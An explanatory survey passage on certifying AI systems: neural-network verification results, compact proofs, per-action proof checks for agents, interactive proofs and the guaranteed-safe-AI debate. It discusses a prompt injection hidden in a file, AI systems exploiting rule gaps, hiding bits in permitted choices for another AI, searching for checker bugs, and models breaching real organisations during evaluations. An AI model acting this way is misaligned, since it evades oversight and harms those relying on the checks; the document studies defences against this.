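In the annual VNN-COMP competition, each tool receives a network, a rule and a time limit, and has to prove that the network follows the rule or find an input that breaks it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, proving the rule in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample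 in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without splitting solved 46%.

The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The best results on four of the problem sets show how the share solved varies:

| Networks | Weights | Rule | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets set conditions | 100% of 186 |
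| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system never leaves its safe states | 100% of 12 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | A generated vehicle appears at about the requested distance | 95% of 21 |
| Photo classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to the pixels don't change the label | 80% of 200 |

These percentages depend on how people chose the problems. The photo set, for example, leaves out images that a basic method could already verify. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty, because the rule matters as much. The image generators have only five inputs, and each rule lets them vary within small ranges. Many of the other rules are local too. A proof that one photograph keeps its label under slight changes covers only that photograph and its close variants. The controller rules cover every state of the system, but those systems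 have only two to six dimensions.

Language models are far larger than the networks in the competition. Llama 4 Maverick has about 2,900 times as many weights as the largest of them. One problem set does concern chatbots, which should recognise when a user asks whether they are human or seeks medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The tools verify only the small network, on a box of points that contains the lists for a sentence and its generated rewordings. If a user's wording falls outside the box, the proof doesn't apply.

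Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, much as programmers can write code that is easy to prove things about. Another problem set uses image classifiers trained in this way. One of them, built to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range in each pixel, labelled 83.5% of test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% kept their correct label under such changes. With the same layout and changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Even for networks trained to be verifiable, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts exceeded a 1,000-second limit. A program called ReluSplitter does the opposite of such training by converting a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify, so two parties whose networks behave identically could get different results from the same proctor.

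### Verdicts without certificates

When a tool reports that a network breaks a rule, it must supply an input that causes the violation, and the organisers check this by running the network on it. They have no such check when a tool reports that a rule holds, so they learn of a mistake only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already knew the answer. Some problems therefore contain deliberately hidden counterexamples.

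Verification tools do make mistakes. In the competition, Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A proctor that relied on such a tool would have to include the whole tool in its trusted base, although a checker for the tool's proofs could be much smaller. Ladner and colleagues mention growing research on tools that produce proofs, but requiring such proofs remains a longer-term goal for the competition.

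Rounding adds another gap between the proof and the running system. Many tools model a network using exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each operation. If an output is very close to the rule's limit, the network may follow the rule in exact arithmetic but break it when run. A proctor could require the proof to cover the rounded arithmetic, or require a safety margin larger than any rounding error.

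### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A proof about the 100-unit program is short because it uses the reason the program works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to do the same for trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reconstruct the algorithm a network has learned.

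Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head, a component that sets how much each input contributes to the output. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs. They all used the same method. The head gives each input about 3.4 times as much attention as an input that is smaller by 1, and it copies the input that gets the most. If the inputs are 12, 50, 51 and 7, then 51 gets about 77% of the attention, 50 gets most of the rest, and the model outputs 51.

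The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64<sup>4</sup> inputs, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof relies on the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It covers only inputs with at most three different values (the largest number, the last number and one other) and allows for the worst order. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation to avoid checking even those combinations one by one.

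| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | At least 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup> | At least 95.31% |
| Best sub-cubic proof | 2<sup>21</sup> | At least 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times less computation than the cubic one, but its bound is another 25 points weaker. Across 102 ways of constructing proofs, shorter proofs used more of the explanation, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave better bounds.

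The bounds get worse because the explanation doesn't account for small parts of each model. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy barely changed, but a proof still has to cover that part. Unless somebody proves how the leftover parts interact, the proof must assume that they combine in the most harmful way. These worst-case errors grow with every component they pass through, and Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle. Their models had one layer, whereas large language models have dozens.

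Even the cubic bound would not satisfy a proctor enforcing a rule that allows no exceptions, because it leaves open the possibility of wrong answers on up to 4.69% of inputs, or about 787,000 of them. The accuracy figure also assumes that every input is equally likely, but an opponent who can choose the input will choose one that produces a wrong answer.

Researchers have since extended the method to networks that learn group operations, such as adding hours on a clock face. Earlier explanations of these networks conflicted. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turns a new explanation and an earlier one into proofs, and the new one produces shorter proofs with tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly presents compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is. Judging explanations may be the method's main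 use for now, since the networks it has handled are tiny.

### A proof for each action

Developers can also control a network's actions without proving anything about the network itself. The network proposes an action, and a small trusted program carries it out only if it passes a check. This applies proof-carrying code to single actions, with the network as the untrusted supplier. The size of the network no longer matters, because no proof involves its weights.

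*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of a language model that must tidy a user's project notes by deleting drafts more than 30 days old and merging the rest. The model can act only through four operations, which inspect, read, write and delete files. Each operation has formal conditions that must hold before and after it runs. The trusted program keeps a record of every file's date, content and owner. A request to delete a 45-day-old draft meets the condition and goes ahead. The program blocks a request to delete a note from last week, whether the model made a mistake or followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a file. The program then continues with the remaining steps and lists the blocked ones for the user.

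An action's effect may also depend on things the agent can't see or that change before the action takes place. Suppose an agent has promised to keep at least 100 in an account. It sees a balance of 500 and wants to pay out 300, but a bill of up to 150 may arrive first. The balance could then fall to 50, so the agent can't prove that the payment keeps the promise. A payment of 250 leaves at least 100 in every case and can be certified. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) addresses such cases by requiring a proof for each call the agent makes to an outside tool. The proof has to cover every modelled effect, including those that depend on hidden information or on permitted changes before the call runs. Finding one can take a lot of search. If the agent fails, the call doesn't run and the task may remain unfinished, but the contract still holds under the stated assumptions.

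*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses a solver for the search. The language model must express each action in a fixed format, and the solver looks for a situation in which the current state, the action and the safety axioms are all true. If it finds one, the action is consistent with the axioms. This is enough when the recorded state settles every relevant fact. If a relevant fact is unknown, an action can pass this check and still break an axiom. For example, the payment of 300 is consistent with keeping the promise, because the bill might never arrive. To rule out a violation, the solver has to prove that there is no situation in which the action breaks an axiom, as in the eBPF scheme.

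A fourth system, *ActGov* (2026), applies formally verified policies to each call and returns "allow" or "deny", with no separate proof attached to the call. The policies examine short records, with entries such as whether an action is high-risk, instead of the agent's full history. This keeps the verdicts predictable, but a wrong entry can lead to a wrong verdict.

Like a run-time monitor, these checks can block a forbidden action but can't make the network take a required one. To enforce the one-bit rule, the trusted program would have to output C itself whenever the bit is 1, and the network would determine the output only when the bit is 0. A rule about the quality of the result is even harder to enforce. The tidying agent could delete only old drafts, as permitted, and still merge the remaining notes into a useless document.

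### When a permitted action takes effect late

A check before each action also assumes that the action will have the effect that was checked. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied cases where it doesn't. Suppose an agent may merge a change into a software project on GitHub once somebody has approved it. The agent reads the change, confirms that it is the approved version and requests the merge. If someone replaces that version after the agent last reads it but before the merge, GitHub merges text that nobody approved.

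GitHub's own interface prevents this by letting the caller name the version to merge. The official tool through which AI agents use GitHub offered no such option in the release that Santos-Grueiro tested. No program limited to that tool can guarantee both that the approved version gets merged and that no other version does. The version may change between the program's last check and the merge, however many times the program checks. If the program gives up, the approved change stays unmerged. His software, EffectBound, records such arguments as certificates of impossibility, which a checker can verify.

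He tested six such paths in GitHub, in Kubernetes, which runs applications across many computers, and in NATS and Kafka, which pass messages between programs. In each trial he paused authorised work, changed the permission or the data, and then released the work.

| System | Unwanted effect | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Merge of a version that nobody approved | 25 of 25 trials | 0 of 25 |
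| NATS | Two outputs from one authorised request | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NATS | Output from a message deleted after delivery | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Kubernetes | An object gains privileges after the check | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Kubernetes | An object appears after its creator loses permission | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka | A record gets written after its writer loses permission | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

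The repairs tied the action to the approved version or request, repeated the check at the last moment, or waited for earlier work to finish. Legitimate work still completed in every trial that tested for this. He constructed the delays himself, so the trials show that the gaps exist and that the repairs close them, but not how often the gaps cause trouble. The Kafka repair reduced the write rate by 15% to 19% in his test set-up.

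Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that EffectBound's method is correct for any finite model of such a system, and to check all 17 certificates he published, 15 of which show that no strategy works. The proofs don't establish that a model includes every route by which an authorised action can take effect, or that the real system always behaves as the model describes. For these he relied on documentation, source code and tests. One person wrote all the models.

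His own work on Kafka shows why this matters. His first model correctly established that every server had applied the withdrawal of a permission. But the model ended there, and a request that a server had approved earlier could still write its record afterwards. The analysis was therefore wrong about what the application needed, even though it was right about the model. EffectBound gives no verdict when evidence for part of a model is missing, which happened with seven of eight operations in one test, but it can't detect a route that was left out of the model entirely.

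Agents may be especially exposed to such gaps because they often reach a service through a simplified tool. Santos-Grueiro followed one safety-relevant control through each of 20 operations. The programming libraries kept all 20 controls, but the tools for agents kept only 11 intact, omitted two, weakened two and moved five to a different point in the process.

### Do AI-written proofs make certificates cheap?

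If every program or action needs its own certificate, somebody has to produce many proofs. AI systems could write them, since nobody has to trust the prover. AI agents wrote long Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues, which shows that such systems can already produce proof text in bulk. For many simple rules, certificates were easy to produce even without AI. For example, an ordinary solver produced the eBPF certificate.

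Other parts of verification don't get easier as quickly. People still have to read the statement that a proof establishes, along with its definitions. When proofs are easy to produce, the checker also has to be more reliable, because an AI system that searches hard for anything the checker accepts may find a bug instead of a valid proof.

AI can also write verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. It came second in the 2026 competition with 3,108 problems solved, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. That is strong evidence that it works, but it gives verdicts without certificates, so anyone who relies on it has to trust code that an AI system wrote. They wouldn't have to trust that code if the tool also produced proofs that a small checker could verify.

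A better prover helps only if a proof of manageable length exists, and for a trained network one often may not. The small transformers needed long proofs for good bounds because parts of them followed no known pattern, and a network that breaks the rule on some input cannot be proved to follow it. AI-written proofs therefore help more with certifying programs designed for proof than with certifying networks. A network could instead write a short program and a certificate for it, and its owner could submit the program to the proctor. The program will follow the rule, but it can't apply the network's judgement to situations that the network didn't foresee when writing it.

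### Training a verifier to question a stronger system

Some rules cannot be stated formally. For example, a customer may want to know whether code meets a specification written in ordinary English. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) address such cases in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. A trusted but weaker AI system, the verifier, exchanges messages with a stronger, untrusted one, the prover, and then accepts or rejects the code.

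The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which the verifier asks questions and may toss coins. In a classic example, the prover claims that two diagrams of points joined by lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the diagrams, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the diagrams differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy gives no clue, so the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

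Soundness and completeness here are probabilities. An interactive proof has two error rates, ε<sub>c</sub> and ε<sub>s</sub>, which must add up to less than 1:

- If the claim is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>c</sub>.
- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>s</sub>, whatever the prover does.

The errors ε<sub>c</sub> and ε<sub>s</sub> correspond to the proctor's error rates δ and ε in the one-bit game, where compliance pays if δ + 2ε is at most 1. An interactive proof can therefore meet the definition and still be too weak to make compliance pay. With ε<sub>c</sub> = 0.1 and ε<sub>s</sub> = 0.5, the rates add up to 0.6, but compliance earns 1.9 and defection 2. In the diagram example, asking more questions with fresh coin tosses solves this by making ε<sub>s</sub> as small as desired.

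In a neural interactive proof, the verifier learns from labelled examples how to question the prover, so researchers estimate its error rate from examples. For the diagrams, by contrast, a short argument proves that no prover can do better than guess. Training usually aims for a low average error, but Hammond and Adam-Day argue that safety requires a low worst-case error. Suppose a verifier judges 9,999 of 10,000 programs correctly but always accepts the remaining one, which is faulty. Its average error is 0.01%, while its worst-case error is 100%. A prover that gains from acceptance will look for the faulty program, and asking again doesn't help because the verifier makes the same mistake every time. Training against the worst examples in a data set reduces this risk but can't cover examples outside the set.

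The form of the exchange also affects what can be proved. An earlier design by Anil and colleagues (2021) has the prover send one message, after which the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the two can reach equilibrium in this game without forming a valid proof system, so successful training guarantees little. Their own designs allow many rounds, and some add a second prover that the verifier can use to cross-check the first. In theory, these changes let the verifier settle harder problems. Other versions use extra verifiers to keep the exchange zero-knowledge.

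Experiments by other researchers have had mixed results, as Hammond and Adam-Day summarise them. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that repeated training made helpful provers more accurate and the verifier harder to fool. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had two provers debate in front of a verifier. This worked better than a single prover giving advice, but the gain over the verifier's unaided judgement was fairly small, perhaps partly because they had not trained their models for the task.

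Two parties who distrust each other also need a verifier that both accept. Anyone can recheck a certificate with their own checker, but the record of an exchange between two networks is convincing only to people who already trust the network used as the verifier. Each party could train its own verifier and use it to question the other's system, but each would have only its own estimate of how often that verifier can be made to accept a false claim.

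## Does following the stated rules make behaviour acceptable?

A certificate that two parties both accept establishes that an AI system follows the rule as written, as long as certain assumptions about the world are true. The system may still behave in ways that neither party would have agreed to if the rule leaves something out or depends on a word with no agreed formal meaning, or if the assumptions are false.

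### Gaps between rule, meaning and world

A self-driving car could come with a proof that it never drives into anything. Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on provably safe AI, describes how somebody who controlled many vehicles could use them to block roads and extort money. Each car would still be following its rule, since a parked car doesn't drive into anything. The rule applies to each car separately, so it doesn't prevent the harm that many cars can cause by where they stop. Omohundro therefore wants proofs at several levels, including the social level. Once somebody notices a gap like this, the parties can often repair it, for example by limiting how many cars under one person's control may stop on the same road.

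A vague word is harder to fix, because the parties may not agree on a replacement. Suppose they want a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the effects of advice depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases of harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful has the problem Wooldridge found with rules about a program's beliefs. A measurable rule, such as "nobody who follows the advice needs hospital treatment within a month", would forbid telling someone with appendicitis to see a surgeon, and would allow telling someone to put their savings into a fraud.

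Even a complete and precise rule fails if the model of the environment is wrong. A developer might prove that an AI model attacks only machines on a test network, assuming that the network is sealed off from real networks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A valid proof that assumed a correct configuration would not have protected those organisations.

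Assumptions can also become false later. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The cars' earlier safety record then no longer applies.

### The case for demanding proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, so that it provably meets requirements that people specify. They argue that no other path guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Omohundro restates the reason in a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, saying that a complex system without a proof of safety probably has weaknesses, and that a powerful AI will probably find and exploit them.

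Testing gives little protection against such an opponent. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release.

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the earlier scheme, which covered agents that tidy files or make payments, to much more dangerous actions. A gatekeeper would check a proof that each action follows the agreed rules, so nobody would need to understand the AI system.

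In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making AGI illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But drug companies get their figures from trials on patients, so the comparison supports requiring measured risks more than requiring proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts:

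- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The specification corresponds to the proctor's rule. The world model lets that rule cover an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

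Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a chemical tank, and the specification is that the temperature never exceeds 50 degrees. According to the world model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by 1 to 3 degrees. The thermometer reads 30 and is accurate to within 2 degrees. If the system proposes five minutes of heating, the temperature can reach at most 32 + 15 = 47, so the verifier accepts. It rejects seven minutes because the temperature could reach 32 + 21 = 53, although it would probably stay lower.

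The guarantee may also be a probability. Suppose the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for *n* steps. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. They therefore suggest certifying some systems for a limited time, after which each system must be certified again or move to a safe state. Somebody has to estimate ε from experience, because no proof within the model can supply it.

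Developers could reuse a world model and specification for many AI systems, so each new certificate would take less work to produce. Rival states could check each other's certificates without trusting each other, much as they verify compliance with nuclear treaties.

### Can anyone model the world closely enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs of this kind will not protect people from the most serious AI threats in the near term. His first example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing or about whether a transistor might fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still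 leave about 80% of the risk.

The physical effects that matter most are the hardest to model. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was about the limit at the time. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex.

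A perfect simulation would still need accurate starting data. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics alone do not supply.

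Social effects raise the same difficulty. A chatbot's developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so even the definition of misinformation is open to dispute.

Ammann's main reply is that a world model has to be true but need not be exact. The model of the tank gives a limit for the temperature after five minutes rather than a prediction, and a rough thermometer reading is enough to set that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly, by listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

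This answers the demand for complete starting data but leaves open how wide the ranges must be. Suppose engineers knew only that a minute of heating raises the temperature by between 0 and 30 degrees. That model would almost certainly be true, but the verifier would reject even one minute of heating. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who also gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, commented under Ammann's essay that it was "risible" to claim that it is feasible to build models both true and narrow enough to be useful. Another commenter asked what such a model of human psychology would look like. Ammann had already conceded that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommended it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains.

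A run-time monitor can catch some errors in the model. Suppose the heater develops a fault and raises the temperature by 12 degrees in the first minute. The thermometer then reads at least 38, but the model allows at most 37. The monitor therefore switches the heater off, with the tank no hotter than 44 degrees. Monitoring is compatible with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model, although Hatfield-Dodds, who approves of monitoring, thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring works only if the error shows before the damage is done and there is a safe state to return to, and neither is true once a laboratory has posted a dangerous virus.

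### Three rules for a DNA machine

Much of the published dispute is about machines that synthesise DNA, and the two sides often have different rules in mind.

| Rule | What a proof would need | What the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes nothing harmful | A definition of harm and a model of the human body | Nobody can yet state it precisely |
| It makes nothing that could help a virus enter a human cell | A model of how viral proteins interact with proteins on the cell's surface | It blocks some useful gene therapies and misses other routes to harm |
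| It makes only sequences on an approved list | A comparison with the list, and a machine nobody can tamper with | It blocks everything new and is only as safe as the list |

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both attack the first rule, which Hatfield-Dodds says would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann defends the second but admits that the full scheme built on it is too hard for current technology. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark always meant only the third, with a biosafety board deciding what goes on the list. Dickson had some reason for his reading, though, because one example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a system that rejects any sequence that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health.

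Compliance with the third rule is by far the easiest to prove because people have already made the difficult judgement. The proof can stop a machine's user from bypassing the board, but it can't show that the listed sequences are safe.

### What remains in dispute

Both sides accept that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but they may still be false.

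The two sides also disagree less about certainty than they seem to. Dickson thinks the advocates are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme in this field, replied that a specification can allow some probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a zero rate. This is true of guaranteed safe AI, but Tegmark and Omohundro made stronger claims.

A commenter on Dickson's essay raises an objection in principle that is harder to answer. The commenter accepts that people can prove that a program does what its owner wants, even under attack, but argues that proving it does no damage elsewhere would require a description of everything it might damage. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. No rule can list such requests in advance, and a rule that forbade any effect on other computers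 would make the program useless.

Omohundro's approach is instead to prove that no series of requests can make the database leak or lose data. Its owners then don't need a guarantee about every program that contacts it, and the specification becomes difficult but ordinary rather than impossible. However, this protects only systems that somebody has secured, and another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

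The participants also disagreed about physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics next changes. Omohundro replied to Dickson that the known laws already cover everything in ordinary human experience. A long argument followed about whether those laws alone could predict how water freezes. The answer matters little for certificates, because even the commenter who defended the known laws had in mind an impossibly powerful computer.

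Other disagreements are about how much work modelling takes and how soon AI could help with it. Dickson accepts that AI will help people find proofs, but he expects little help with writing models, on which experts have already worked for millions of hours. He argues that an AI that only matched those experts might not change much, and that one powerful enough to make a large difference would arrive too late to be made safe this way. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling much sooner, as they have done for programming, with people checking the results.

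Hatfield-Dodds objects instead that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the most dangerous general AI to show that it is important. He called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Defenders answered that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way.

### Where the programme stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described by either side is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started in 2024 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan published in May 2026, that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper.

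The programme has since cancelled a planned investment in machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that new AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. It also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, but projects from the first round will run to completion. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

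Its first priority is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will use AI to help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. ARIA's call for proposals requires teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they expect, and a separate team will try to break what they build. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

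These changes don't settle the argument with the critics. ARIA attributes them to the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, and it still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. But the cancelled round could have provided evidence about modelling the physical world, which the critics doubt most. Success in cybersecurity would do less to answer that doubt, since Dickson already agrees that verifying code is worthwhile. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

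### Keeping the letter of a rule

Certification prevents open violations, so a party that wants to cheat has to look for gaps in the rule. A precise, published rule also makes those gaps easier to find. Suppose several parties draw on the stock of 100 units from the earlier example, and want nobody to take more than a fair share. Each submits a program certified never to request more than 20 units at a time. One party's program can still take the whole stock by making five requests of 20.

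The others change the rule to "never request more than 20 units in total". The program then pays four other programs to make requests on its behalf. The parties might forbid a program from causing others to make requests for it, but then they need a formal definition of "cause" and a model of the other programs' dealings. Each amendment comes closer to what the parties meant, but relies more on words that are hard to define and on facts that the proctor can't check.

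Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A substitute for "harm" may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail when a capable system searches for exceptions. They therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so it gains nothing by pushing further. This removes any incentive to push further that comes from the specification, but the party in the example still wants the other 80 units.

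A system can also exploit the choices a rule leaves open. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the system can hide 10 bits of information in its choice among them, perhaps for another AI system to read. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that the system's response time could convey more. The requirement also rules out most ordinary tasks, which have many acceptable answers, unless the parties agree on a way to choose one. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a looser limit on the hidden information.

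Amendable rules help when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can withstand the first loss. They don't help in a single game, because a program that finds a gap in the rules takes the units before the parties can close the gap. The party that benefits from a gap also has a reason to block the amendment. Certificates that expire, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for other reasons, weaken that party's position because the others can refuse to renew under the old rule. But the others can also threaten to refuse renewal to win unrelated concessions, so the conflict over who chooses the rules returns at every renewal.

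People can review a rule before anyone relies on it. Ammann expects this review to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs. ARIA's programme is funding tools that show reviewers surprising cases, such as a program that makes five requests of 20. These tools search within the model, so they would miss the paid helpers if the model didn't include payments between programs.

Reviewers could instead judge each action as it comes up, which would catch some abuses that no rule anticipated. The parties would then have to trust the reviewer's judgement, and a proctor was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. They can limit this trust by letting the reviewer block certified actions but never approve uncertified ones. A biased reviewer could then obstruct one side but could not let the other break the rule. Reviewing every action would also slow an AI system to human speed, so the parties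 would probably reserve review for actions they can't undo.
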